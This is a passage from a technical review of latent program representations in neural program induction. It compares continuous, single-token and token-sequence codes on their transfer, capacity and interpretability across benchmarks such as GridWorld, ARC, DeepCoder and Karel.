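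The single token transfers well to new inputs but cannot represent a new move. This failure is easy to detect because the code also gets its own example wrong. The single token scores exactly zero on longer programs, which suggests that these programs do not reduce to familiar moves, as "up, down, up, right" would reduce to "up, right". The token sequence's score of 0.845 on the same programs therefore measures how well it handles longer combinations.

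### Multiplication and image edits

In the second domain, a program multiplies its input number by 2, 3, 5 or 7, up to three times in training and four to six times in the test of longer programs. In the hardest setting, "multiply by 3" and "multiply by 5" never appear on their own. The table shows only transfer.

| Code | Familiar programs | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
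| Continuous vector | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Single token | 0.668 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Token sequence | 0.792 | 0.345 | 0.038 |
| Token sequence with search | 0.809 | 0.759 | 0.524 |

Long programs need search here. To explain how 73 becomes 273,750, the model has to find four multiplications by 5, one by 3 and one by 2, and carry them out exactly. The selector alone rarely manages this, but sampling 1,024 programs raises transfer from 0.038 to 0.524. When training includes all the short programs, transfer rises from 0.023 to 0.707. Baek and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the right operations and mainly has trouble choosing among them. Similarly, the Neural Language Interpreter's executor generalised but its encoder did not.

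The search needs little guidance to find such a program. If four tokens stand for the four multiplications, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences of six tokens, and 30 of them multiply by 3,750, because order doesn't matter. Even 1,024 random draws would contain about seven correct sequences. Multiplying by 7 six times is harder to find, since only one sequence does it.

The single token's score drops from 0.890 on its own example to 0.668 on new inputs. Stored answers can't explain the drop, because there are only 40 tokens and thousands of possible answers. A token might stand for one multiplication on some numbers and a different one on others, or the executor might make arithmetic mistakes. A gap between the two scores is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

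For the third domain, Baek and colleagues applied eight edits, such as rotating, brightening or masking part of an image, to small photographs. They measured error as the average pixel difference from the correct image. With a third of the combinations in training, the token sequence had an error of 0.12 on new combinations, while both monolithic codes had 0.17. Returning the image unedited gives 0.212, so more than half of the original difference remains even with the token sequence. On longer edits, the errors were 0.13 for the token sequence and 0.19 for the monolithic codes, compared with 0.271 for no edit.

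The continuous code does not collapse on images. Its error on familiar edits was 0.05 on its own example and 0.08 on new ones. This may be because the answer is too large to store in the code. A photograph has 3,072 values and the code has only 16, whereas the answer in GridWorld is a single cell.

### Whether tokens made the difference

The continuous code's near-zero transfer depends heavily on how it was trained. A continuous code can hold a program if its training prevents it from holding the answer, as the LPN's does. Macfarlane and Bonnet never let the LPN's encoder process the pair it has to predict, so all of the LPN's accuracy figures are transfer scores. On ARC puzzles that resembled its training data, the LPN produced the right output for new inputs 80% of the time.

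Baek and colleagues could not have used the same protection, because leaving a pair out requires other pairs with the same program. They argue that grouping pairs by program is already a form of supervision, since it shows which differences between examples are irrelevant to the program. They want a method that can learn from ordinary video, where nobody has sorted the events by cause. Their comparison shows that a vector trained on ungrouped pairs can fail badly, but it does not show that vectors cannot represent reusable programs.

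Researchers who train robots from video have the same problem. Their models infer a "latent action" from two consecutive frames, then predict the second frame from the first frame and this code, so the code can store the content of the second frame instead of the action. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) attributes this shortcut to the encoder's direct access to the frame the model has to predict. It lists discrete tokens and variational autoencoders as common remedies, both of which limit how much information the code can carry. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) proves that, for linear models under certain conditions, every optimal code depends on parts of the next frame that the action does not control, such as a moving background.

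Discrete tokens are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a code from storing the answer instead of the program. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) took codes from one scene, applied them in other scenes where the same action had occurred, and measured how much worse the predictions became. A score of 0 means that the code works equally well everywhere, and 1 is the score of a code that stores only the next frame. Across four game environments, LAPO, which uses discrete codes, scored between 0.35 and 0.68. CLAW's continuous code scored lower than LAPO in every game, between 0.17 and 0.51.

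They achieved this with a second prediction task in which the model receives the code without the first frame. If it can still predict the next frame, the code must contain part of the answer, so training penalises the encoder for success on this task. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. A low score can also mean that the model ignores the code. A third system, AdaWorld, scored 0.01 in one game, but replacing its codes with random ones barely changed its predictions.

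Limiting capacity also keeps some continuous codes from holding the answer. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) joined unrelated videos, so that only a code containing the next frame could predict what came after the cut. Prediction errors rose, which suggests none of the models it studied could copy the frame. Codes with more capacity lost more accuracy when applied to another video, but were still more accurate than the more restricted ones.

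Capacity is also a plausible explanation for the difference between the vector and the single token in GridWorld. Within each domain, Baek and colleagues gave all their models the same pretrained encoder and decoder, and selector and executor networks of the same dimensions. The codes themselves differed in size:

| Code | GridWorld | Multiplication | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vector | 16 numbers | 4 numbers | 16 numbers |
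| Single token | 36 tokens | 40 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Token sequence | 6 tokens, up to 4 steps | 16 tokens, up to 3 steps | 16 tokens, up to 3 steps |

The step limits are those used in training. For longer programs, the limits rise to 10, 6 and 6.

A single token from a vocabulary of 36 cannot specify which of 100 cells the object ended up in, but it can specify any of the 11 training programs. The token therefore has to represent something that applies to many starting cells, most obviously a move. A continuous code of sixteen real numbers can easily store a cell. One with much less capacity might have transferred as well as the token did, but Baek and colleagues did not report such a test for GridWorld.

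The token sequence needs a different explanation, because six tokens in up to four steps give 1,554 possible codes, more than enough to number the cells. But each token has to act on a valid grid, which makes it hard to build up an answer over several steps. If a token meant "put the object in row 3, column 5", it would override every token before it, so six such tokens could reach only six cells, while tokens that move the object can reach all of them. A version with 36 tokens could have stored any answer in two steps, using one token for each row and one for each column, yet it transferred just as well.

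The single token and the token sequence are both discrete, so discreteness alone can't explain the sequence's success on new combinations. The sequence also has several steps, grounded states and more computation, since its executor runs up to four times in training instead of once. Baek and colleagues did not test a sequence of continuous vectors executed in the same way. The closest evidence is that, without discrete codes, the Neural Language Interpreter failed on unfamiliar programs, though that variant may never have learned the training programs.

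### A harder test with several examples

In November 2026, most of the same researchers published a harder benchmark in *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026). It uses 15 × 15 grids with objects of various shapes and colours. The operations include rotating, reflecting, recolouring and moving an object by its own height or width. Training still uses ungrouped pairs, but each test task provides two to five pairs that share a program. The models infer a code from each pair, try it on the others, and keep the code that fits best. This helps filter out codes that store the answer to one pair.

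The table shows results for one object and one operation. The last row is a transformer with no program code. It adapts some of its weights to the given pairs before predicting the new output.

| Model | All given pairs correct | New output correct | Fits all pairs, fails on new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vector | 34.7% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| Single token | 74.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| Token sequence | 97.5% | 96.5% | 2.4% |
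| Adapted transformer | 99.95% | 13.1% | 86.9% |

The three codes rank in the same order as before, but the continuous code now transfers about a quarter of the time. Both the larger pictures and the choice between several codes may have helped. The adapted transformer reproduced nearly every pair it had adapted to but failed on most new inputs, which shows that a network can also store answers in its weights.

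Gradient search on the vector had almost no net effect, even with several pairs to fit. It corrected 3.8% of the single-operation tasks and broke 3.4%. The same kind of search helps the LPN much more, probably because the LPN's training forces its vectors to work on new inputs. Without such training, many vectors fit the examples but fail on new inputs, and the search can settle on one of them.

The token-sequence model solved 88.2% of tasks with two operations, and the single-token model solved 61.6%. The gap is much smaller than in GridWorld because the two-step programs were not held out of training. The single-token model had 40 tokens for eight operations and dozens of two-step combinations, so it may also have run out of tokens.

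The Neural Theorizer still failed most of the benchmark. It reached only the second of eight levels with one object, and did not pass the first level with several. In the setting with two objects, it got only 53% of new outputs right even when its code fitted all the given pairs. It often applied the right operation to the wrong object. In one example, the true program changed the first object in reading order, but the model changed the rightmost one, and both rules fitted the given pairs. Here the code held a program rather than an answer, but the wrong one. GridWorld avoids this ambiguity because it has one object, and a single pair is enough to determine the move.

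### What each token does

Transfer tests a whole code. To find out what a single token does, Baek and colleagues run it by itself on many inputs and compare the results with those of each true operation. They record the matches in a *code–primitive alignment matrix*:

$$C_{i,j} = \sum_{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{token } i \text{ and operation } j \text{ give the same output on } x_n\big]$$

In the isolated-effect test described earlier, a token that means "right" should match the operation "right" on almost every input and match no other operation. For GridWorld with a third of the programs in training, the published matrix is close to one-to-one. In the multiplication task, the model had 16 tokens available but used only those for the four true operations.

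The image matrix is weaker evidence. Edited photographs rarely match exactly, so Baek and colleagues assign each result to the operation with the most similar output. A token that does something between brightening and changing the hue still counts as one or the other. When training included two thirds of the combinations, three of the eight edits never appeared alone, and the matrix shows a token for each of them.

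The *primitiveness* score summarises how many of the true operations the tokens cover. It is calculated on a set of pairs $(x, y)$ that each result from a single operation:

$$\text{Primitiveness} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{i} \; \mathbf{1}\big[\text{token } i \text{ turns } x \text{ into } y\big]$$

The Neural Theorizer scored 1.000 in the hardest GridWorld setting. A model that had only memorised the training programs would have scored 0.25, because "up" was the only single-step program among them. The Neural Theorizer had to infer "right" from longer programs, for example by comparing "down, right" with "down, right, right". It had fewer tokens than training programs, which favoured reusing tokens across programs.

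Primitiveness also measures isolated effect, but it is a weaker test than the matrix because a different token can succeed on each input. If one token moved the object right in the left half of the grid and another did so in the right half, the score for "right" would be perfect, though neither token would reliably move the object right. A vocabulary of 100 tokens that each put the object in a particular cell would also score 1.000, though none of them would be a move. Six tokens can't do this, and it would show up in the matrix, which counts each token separately.

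Neither measure tests whether specific tokens are associated with specific operations. *BabyTheorist* (Baek et al.) plots codes for single operations, coloured by operation, but does not report how often each token accompanies each operation.

The transfer scores for new and longer programs provide evidence on whether the tokens can be recombined. These scores are more informative here than in most models because the matrix shows what the tokens do alone, and the new programs need them in new sequences. However, a correct final grid does not prove that every token had its usual effect.

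In three of the *BabyTheorist* tests, the model rotated an object correctly but then moved it by 3, 3 and 4 cells instead of 4, 5 and 5. When Baek and colleagues decoded the rotated state into a picture, encoded that picture again and applied the same token, all three distances were right. The state after the rotation must therefore have differed from the state encoded from the same picture, despite the grounding loss. A rotation swaps an object's height and width, so the state may have kept some trace of the old dimensions. In three other examples, re-encoding turned a correct result into a wrong one. These are selected cases, so they do not show how common the problem is.

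The tokens also need not match human concepts or the true causes of a change, as Baek and colleagues caution. Even GridWorld allows more than one vocabulary. A model could learn "up", "down", "down and right" and "down and left", and produce "right" by combining "down and right" with "up". Its codes could transfer perfectly, but its primitiveness would be only 0.5. Researchers can detect this mismatch with the score because they chose the four moves themselves. Ordinary video has no such list to compare the tokens with.

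## How much a program code can express

The Neural Theorizer needed only six tokens for GridWorld. A small vocabulary is easier to inspect because a reader has fewer meanings to learn, but it limits how many different programs a short code can represent. This limit is easy to calculate for hard codes.

### Counting the codes

Suppose a code has $T$ positions, each holding one of $K$ tokens. There are $K$ choices at every position, so there are $K^T$ codes. An executor that receives only a code and an input treats two programs with the same code identically, so it can carry out at most $K^T$ different programs. In bits, the limit is

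$$\log_2 K^T = T \log_2 K .$$

The Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) has 512 ($2^9$) tokens, so each position carries at most 9 bits. Baek and colleagues also tested the Neural Theorizer with 36 tokens instead of six.

| Code | Tokens | Positions | Possible codes | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, composed primitives | 512 | 4 | 69 billion | 36 |
| NLI, shifts | 512 | 10 | about $10^{27}$ | 90 |
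| Neural Theorizer | 6 | 4 | 1,296 | 10.3 |
| Neural Theorizer, larger vocabulary | 36 | 4 | 1,679,616 | 20.7 |
| Single-token model, GridWorld | 36 | 1 | 36 | 5.2 |

The last row explains part of an earlier result. GridWorld has 24 different moves of one to three steps, so 36 tokens are enough for all of them. But it has 120 different moves of four to eight steps if no steps cancel out, so the single-token model could not have represented most of these, however well it was trained.

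The model failed on the 13 held-out short moves for a different reason: it learned no token for a move that was missing from the training data. It did have enough tokens, since the same model transferred 92% of the short moves to new inputs when Baek and colleagues put all 24 in the training data.

The limit can also be far above the number of programs a model can express, because many codes do the same thing. NLI can make 59,049 codes from its two shift tokens and skips, which amounts to 15.8 bits, but a list of 20 elements has only 20 different shifts, which need 4.3 bits.

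These counts need two qualifications. NLI's published accuracy comes from soft codes, whose weights can carry more than 9 bits per position. The Latent Programmer can write different programs from the same code, because its decoder also receives the specification.

### What fits in a vector

The Latent Program Network (LPN) for ARC-AGI stores a program as 256 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 8,192 bits, 91 times as many as NLI's longest code has. Most of these bits are unusable because the encoder adds random noise to each number during training, so the executor cannot rely on the digits that the noise scrambles.

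Dieleman, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-rate discrete representation learning*, point out that the number of available bits strictly limits a discrete code, whereas training usually limits a continuous one only softly, through a penalty. In the LPN, this penalty is the KL term of the training loss. For one number whose Gaussian has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

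in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. The average of this quantity over all examples is an upper bound on the information the number carries. If the codes for all examples together follow the standard normal distribution, the bound is exact and simplifies to $\log_2(1/\sigma)$ bits.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Bits per number | Bits in 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 850 |

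A very noisy vector of 256 numbers carries about as much information as four NLI tokens. Averaging the vectors from several examples reduces the noise. With four examples that have the same mean, $\sigma$ halves and each number gains one bit.

Each nat of information stored in the code adds the weight $\beta$ to the loss, so storing another nat lowers the total loss whenever it reduces the prediction error by more than $\beta$. In Baek and colleagues' multiplication task, the continuous code has only four numbers, but $\beta$ is 0.0002. A six-digit answer takes at most 20 bits, or 13.8 nats, which adds less than 0.003 to the loss. Four numbers with a noise of 0.03 can hold 20 bits, so the code can store the whole answer.

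In GridWorld, the penalty favours storing the program over storing the answer, which is the object's final cell. Choosing among the 11 training programs takes 3.5 bits, while choosing among the 100 possible final cells takes 6.6 bits. The difference is 2.2 nats, but with a $\beta$ of 0.01 it changes the loss by only 0.022. The encoder may still store the answer if the executor can use it more easily than a program.

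Test-time search can choose an exact vector without noise, but this may not add much capacity, because an executor trained on noisy codes has learned to respond similarly to nearby vectors.

### Three different limits

A model may fail to express a program because there are too few codes, because there are enough codes but none makes the executor carry out the program, or because a suitable code exists but neither the encoder nor the search finds it. People call all three problems a lack of capacity, but they have different remedies.

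Gradient search raises NLI's accuracy on longer shifts from 0.00 to 0.99, so NLI fails without search because it does not find the right code. The discrete LPN fails on the same shifts even with search, more likely because of its single-pass executor, although a failed search does not prove that no suitable code exists.

A larger vector would not give the LPN more steps of computation. Macfarlane and Bonnet feed the whole code to the executor as a single vector in front of the input grid, and the same number of layers process it whatever its size.

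The multiplication task helps to separate these limits. There are 34 different products of up to three factors chosen from 2, 3, 5 and 7, and Baek and colleagues trained on 18, 26 or all 34. The table gives transfer accuracy on the programs included in training.

| Training programs | Single token | Token sequence | Token sequence with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.668 | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| 26 | 0.572 | 0.731 | 0.939 |
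| 34 | 0.475 | 0.675 | 0.954 |

The single-token model always has enough tokens, 40, to give each program its own, but its accuracy still falls as the number of programs grows. The token-sequence model's accuracy also falls without search. Search improves it, so the executor can carry out the programs, but the selector does not reliably find their codes. For the single-token model, one could check whether any token works by trying all 40 on each example.

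Finding codes can be slow. Sampling 1,024 programs per example took 4.9 seconds per batch, compared with 0.03 seconds without search. A larger vocabulary can make codes harder to find. With one token for each of the four factors, one in 137 random six-token sequences multiplies by 3,750. Adding 12 tokens that do nothing would reduce that to about one in 559,000.

### The best size for the Latent Programmer

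Hong and colleagues tested these trade-offs in the Latent Programmer by varying the vocabulary and the compression factor (program tokens per latent token). They used a budget of ten candidate programs. The bit counts in the table are for a program of 32 DSL tokens.

| Compression factor | Vocabulary | Latent tokens | Bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 85 | 52% |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 43 | 55% |
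| 8 | 40 | 4 | 21 | 49% |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 27 | 48% |
| 4 | 100 | 8 | 53 | 51% |

The intermediate setting did best in both comparisons, as Hong and colleagues had expected. Too little compression or too many tokens makes the right code hard to predict, while too much compression or too few tokens makes the code leave out information the decoder needs. The search considers only three codes per task at this budget, so the predictor has to rank a good one very near the top.

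The exact optimum is uncertain. The same default settings scored 57% in the main results, two points more than here, so a lead of three or four points over the larger codes could partly be chance. The drops to 48% and 49% for the smaller codes are bigger and less likely to be chance.

The best size also depends on the language. For Python, a search over settings led Hong and colleagues to a vocabulary of 400.

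### When short programs need special tokens

In the Neural Theorizer, a larger vocabulary helped, but a strong preference for short programs undid the benefit. The factor $\lambda$ sets this preference by multiplying the training error once for each step. With $\lambda = 1.2$, a two-step program is chosen over a one-step program only if its error is at least 17% lower. The table gives results for GridWorld with a third of the short programs in training. Primitiveness is the share of single moves that some token can reproduce, and the last three columns give transfer.

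| Tokens | $\lambda$ | Primitiveness | Familiar programs | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Default | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| 36 | Default | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.748 |
| 36 | 1.2 | 0.213 | 0.621 | 0.160 | 0.169 |

With 36 tokens, the model could have given each of the 11 training programs its own token, but at the default setting it still learned all four single moves. With $\lambda = 1.2$, many tokens stood for combinations such as "right and down". A token that makes a combined move keeps the program short but is of little use for building other moves. Even with $\lambda = 1$, which favors neither short nor long programs, a few tokens stood for combinations.

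The primitiveness of 0.213 is close to the 0.25 that a model would get by memorising the training programs. But this model also memorised poorly, transferring only 62% of the familiar programs, compared with 98% for the single-token model, which had the same number of tokens.

Baek and colleagues base $\lambda$ on the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. However, their formula counts only steps. A step takes 2.6 bits with six tokens and 5.2 bits with 36, and describing what each token does takes more bits. If the formula ignores the vocabulary, adding a special token for "right and down" appears to shorten the description.

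### What one token per step rules out

Macfarlane and colleagues name two limits on what NLI's executor can express. Each step receives exactly one token, so it cannot express an operation with a variable argument, such as `add(k)`, which adds $k$ to every element. The steps also run in a fixed order, without conditional branches.

A token cannot hold `add` while the next one supplies the number, because the executor remembers nothing between steps except the list. The model therefore needs a separate token for each number or has to build large numbers from small ones. For $k$ from 1 to 100, there are many ways to do this:

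| Numbers with their own token | Tokens | Most steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 to 9, and 10, 20, …, 100 | 19 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 6, 13, 39, 52 | 7 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 7 | 6 |
| 1, 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

With four positions, as in the test of composed primitives, NLI could use any of the first three rows. The most compact vocabulary is not always the most readable. The third row's vocabulary is very compact, but 100 becomes 52 + 39 + 6 + 3. A person would find ten steps of ten easier to read, but that program doesn't fit in four positions.

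Giving every pair of operation and numeric argument its own token soon uses up the vocabulary. Five operations with 100 possible arguments each would take 500 of the 512 tokens. If a step could receive the operation and the argument as separate tokens, the same five operations would need only 105.

Reusable steps don't work for every operation. For example, `take(k)` keeps the first $k$ elements of a list, so applying `take(5)` and then `take(3)` has the same effect as `take(3)` alone. Because combining `take` steps never produces a larger $k$ than those already used, each value of $k$ needs its own token unless other operations can produce the same result, such as reversing the list and dropping elements from the other end.

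Branching is a subtler limit, because a single token can contain a condition. The executor is a transformer that processes the whole list, so it could learn a token for "reverse the list if the first element is above 5". But it cannot choose which tokens to run next. Suppose that if the first element is above 5, a program has to reverse the list and then double every element, and otherwise leave the list unchanged. After the reversal, a different element comes first, so the doubling step can no longer check the original condition. One token could do both operations at once, but then the model would not be composing them from separate tokens.

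NLI's executor also replaces the list at every step. In DeepCoder's language, a line can refer to any earlier variable, so a program can sort a list and then add the sorted version to the original, element by element. NLI no longer has the original after sorting, unless training has produced a token that stores a copy of it in the list.

A larger vocabulary would not remove any of these limits. It could only give common combinations their own tokens, as happened in the Neural Theorizer with $\lambda = 1.2$.

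### Longer codes and several codebooks

Adding positions increases the number of codes much faster than adding tokens to the vocabulary. Doubling the number of positions from four to eight would raise NLI's limit from 36 bits to 72, while doubling the vocabulary to 1,024 would raise it only to 40. But each added position requires another run of the executor and gives gradients another step to pass through. Macfarlane and colleagues did not find vanishing or exploding gradients in their experiments, but they warn that harder problems with longer programs could cause them.

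Letting the code length vary adds almost no codes. With a vocabulary of 512 tokens, there are only 0.2% more codes of up to four tokens than codes of exactly four. Variable length helps because simple cases can use fewer bits, which leaves more for complicated ones.

Wyrwiński, Dobek and Krawiec (2026), in *Structure over Pixels*, measured this benefit for images. Their model describes an image with up to 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024 and predicts how many tokens the image needs. They call the sequence a program in a "deliberately thin sense". A network interprets it to reconstruct features of the image, but the sequence does not transform an input. Each token takes 10 bits, and recording the length takes another 6.

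They then tested how well a small network could label the regions of an image from the reconstructed features. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions on two datasets, so higher is better.

| Length | Average bits | VOC | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 tokens | 250 | 66.3 | 25.0 |
| Always 32 tokens | 320 | 67.0 | 25.8 |
| Varies by image | about 250 | 68.6 | 28.0 |
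| Always 64 tokens | 640 | 73.0 | 32.3 |

Distributing an average of 250 bits per image according to need worked better than giving every image 320 bits, but a fixed 640 bits worked better still. NLI's skip token and the Neural Theorizer's stopping rule also let the code length vary, but neither paper compares variable-length codes with fixed-length codes that use the same average number of bits.

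Dieleman and colleagues shorten a code for speech by storing each run of identical values as one value and a count, so a long silence takes up little space. The same method would turn NLI's code for a shift of eight, 231 231 231 231 476 476, into "231 four times, 476 twice". The count would serve as an argument, so `add(73)` would be "add one, 73 times". This is easy to read, but the executor would still have to run 73 times.

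A program code could also use several codebooks, so that each position holds one token from each. A codebook of five operations and another of 100 numbers would provide the separate arguments that NLI lacks. Rounding to the nearest level may suit the numbers better than vector quantisation, because it keeps them in order. Dieleman and colleagues, who use this method, note that it is less suitable for unrelated features, which would include operations such as "add" and "reverse".

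However, nothing forces a model to put operations in one codebook and numbers in the other. Even if it did, the executor would have to handle pairs that never occurred in training, such as "multiply" with 73 when training had paired 73 only with "add". The recombination test would then apply within a single step as well as across steps.

### Integer combinations of basis programs

In *Composed-Program Induction with Latent Program Lattice*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a code that stores how many times each operation occurs. They call their model the Program Lattice Auto Encoder. An abstract with the same title without the hyphen calls it the Program Lattice Transformer.

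An encoder $E$ turns inputs and outputs into vectors, and the difference $E(y) - E(x)$ represents the program that turned $x$ into $y$. The model averages this difference over the given examples to get $\bar\Delta$. A set of $d$ basis programs has the vectors $p_1, \ldots, p_d$, and every composed program is a sum of whole-number multiples of them:

$$p = z_1 p_1 + z_2 p_2 + \cdots + z_d p_d, \qquad z_i \in \mathbb{Z}$$

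These sums form a regular grid of points called a lattice. To infer a program, the model looks for the lattice point closest to $\bar\Delta$. This well-known problem is hard in the worst case, so in practice the model must use approximate methods. To apply the program to a new input, it adds the lattice point to the input's vector and decodes the result.

This handles `add(k)` well. If $p_1$ adds one, then $73p_1$ adds 73 in a single step, and $-73p_1$ subtracts 73. The code is also readable if the basis programs are readable. With four basis programs and counts from −10 to 10, there are $21^4 = 194{,}481$ codes, or 17.6 bits.

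The lattice also offers a way to find smaller primitives. If the basis programs add seven and eight, their difference adds one. Park and colleagues use a standard procedure called lattice reduction to look for shorter basis vectors of this kind, but caution that these vectors may not correspond to meaningful operations.

The basic lattice does not preserve the order of operations, because $p_1 + p_2 = p_2 + p_1$. Shifting a list and then reversing it therefore has the same lattice point as reversing it and then shifting it, although the results differ.

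Park and colleagues propose adding a small perturbation to each basis vector that depends on the vector's position in the program. The perturbations are too small to change which lattice point is closest, so the remaining difference $\bar\Delta - p$ can encode the order. This works only for programs up to a limited length. Ten different operations can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the model has to distinguish all of them by tiny differences, despite any errors in the encoder.

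The model also loses the order of operations when it applies the whole program at once, because it adds only the lattice point and leaves out the perturbation. To use the order, it must recover the sequence and apply the operations one at a time, decoding and re-encoding the result after each step.

Some operations do not fit the lattice even on their own. If $r$ is the vector for reversing a list, then reversing $x$ to get $y$ requires $E(y) - E(x) = r$. Reversing $y$ gives $x$, so $E(x) - E(y) = r$ as well. Both equations can hold only if $r$ is zero, but then the model cannot distinguish a list from its reverse. The vector for sorting must also be zero, because sorting a sorted list changes nothing. So must the vector for a shift that wraps around, because 20 shifts by one place return a list of 20 elements to its original order. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a program's effect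 may not be the same vector for every input.

The lattice suits Baek and colleagues' multiplications much better, since their order doesn't matter and each one can be undone by division. Multiplying by 3,750, for example, would have the counts 1, 1, 4 and 0 for the factors 2, 3, 5 and 7. Park and colleagues plan to first test operations whose order doesn't matter and then ones whose order does, but have not yet published any results.

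## What training on ground-truth programs changes

The Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) and the Neural Theorizer learn their own tokens, so a person has to work out afterwards what each token does. Researchers who generate their own training examples usually know the program behind each one and can use it in training. The Latent Programmer, for instance, is trained to reproduce the program's text. A known program can also serve as an extra input to the encoder or supply the correct result of every intermediate step. Each use trains the code to contain different information, and most do little to make a token match an operation in the DSL.

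### Rewriting the program's text

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, which stores programs as continuous codes and decodes them into text. The programs control an agent in Karel, a grid world with walls and markers. The agent has five actions, such as moving forward, and five perceptions, such as whether the way ahead is clear. Programs in the domain-specific language (DSL) combine these actions and perceptions with loops and conditions.

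LEAPS trains on randomly generated programs, 35,000 of them, with an average length of about 18 DSL tokens. One network encodes the text of a program $\rho$ as a vector $z$, and another writes the text out again. The first loss is that of an ordinary variational autoencoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log p(\rho \mid z) + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \rho) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Training on ground-truth programs rewards the latent code for containing the program's wording, which is a poor guide to what the program does. For example, `repeat(2): move()` and `move() move()` are worded differently but do the same thing, while replacing one `move()` with `turnLeft()` changes a single word and can send the agent somewhere else.

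Trivedi and colleagues therefore add two losses for behaviour. To compute one of them, they run the original and reconstructed programs from the same starting position and compare the actions. The reward is the share of the run before the first difference. If the original program moves, moves, turns left and picks up a marker, and the reconstruction moves three times and picks up a marker, the reward is 2/4. The matching last action doesn't count because it comes after the first difference. Running a program is not differentiable, so training uses REINFORCE, which makes sampled programs with high rewards more probable.

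The other behaviour loss trains a small executor $\pi$ to predict the original program's actions $a_t$ from the code and the current state $s_t$ of the grid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid z, s_t)$$

This loss has ordinary gradients, and it rewards codes that contain the behaviour in a form a neural network can use. Trivedi and colleagues discard this network, the executor, after training.

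To solve a new task, LEAPS samples many vectors, decodes each into a program, runs the programs and shifts its sampling towards the vectors whose programs received the highest rewards. The table shows how well this search imitated four test programs using only the reward. The maximum score is 1.1. The last column shows how similarly programs with neighbouring codes behaved, where 1 means they behaved identically.

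| Training losses | Imitating test programs | Similarity of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Text and reward for behaviour | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Text and predicted actions | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Both behaviour losses seem to help the search, although four programs are a small sample and results on the hardest one varied widely between runs. Only the loss on predicted actions made neighbouring programs behave more alike, and the effect was small. A score of 0.27 means two neighbouring programs typically agreed for about the first quarter of a run. Carvalho and colleagues later included LEAPS in a comparison and found that searching written programs directly works significantly better than searching LEAPS's latent space.

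Training on programs also gave the search useful structures to draw on. A network that learned to write programs from reward alone averaged 0.56. On the hardest test program, it rarely wrote loops or conditions and instead produced long lists of actions.

### Readable programs from an unreadable code

People can read and edit the program that LEAPS decodes from its latent vector, but they don't read the vector itself. Trivedi and colleagues asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve LEAPS programs on three tasks where LEAPS had done poorly. Three edits raised the average reward by 97%, and five edits raised it by 125%. The trial was probably very small, since the acknowledgements thank three people for taking part, but it tests readability more directly than a plot of the latent space does.

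The program decoder makes it possible to produce readable programs, and it would do the same with a discrete code. The Latent Programmer also writes readable programs, from tokens that Hong and colleagues found hard to interpret. Readable programs therefore don't show that a system's latent code is readable too.

The text in LEAPS is also a faithful account of what the agent does, because the agent follows the text. Anything in the vector that the decoder leaves out has no effect on the agent. The text could have been unfaithful if Trivedi and colleagues had kept the small executor to control the agent and used the decoder only to explain the agent's behavior. Both networks would have started from the same vector, but the text might have described a loop that runs until the agent reaches a wall while the executor stopped the agent one cell early.

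Programs with explicit loops can also generalize to larger grids. LEAPS found programs for climbing a staircase on a 12 × 12 grid and for solving a maze on an 8 × 8 grid, and both kept perfect scores on 100 × 100 grids. None of the other methods tested on the larger grids, including neural policies and a decision tree, scored above 0.10.

LEAPS has difficulty producing programs that differ much from its training programs. One task requires the agent to collect a marker from every cell. Trivedi and colleagues' handwritten solution is longer and more complex than most of the random training programs. LEAPS scored 0.45 on this task, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary neural policy.

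### Giving the program to a second encoder

Macfarlane and colleagues use known programs differently in a version of NLI for DeepCoder, the benchmark of list-processing programs. They add a second encoder, which receives the program's text instead of examples. One such text is

`x0 = INPUT | x1 = Map (+1) x0 | x2 = Filter (>0) x1 | x3 = Head x2`

which adds one to every number, keeps the positive ones and returns the first. The program encoder turns this into a code of up to four tokens, from the same codebook of 512 that the example encoder uses. The same executor runs both codes. If $z_S$ is the code from the examples and $z_P$ the code from the program, the prediction loss is

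$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\mathrm{sg}[\theta]}(y \mid x, z_S) \; - \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z_P)$$

Because of the stop-gradient in the first term, the examples train only the example encoder. The executor's weights $\theta$ are trained only on codes made from program text. After training, Macfarlane and colleagues discard the program encoder, and NLI infers programs from examples and searches as before.

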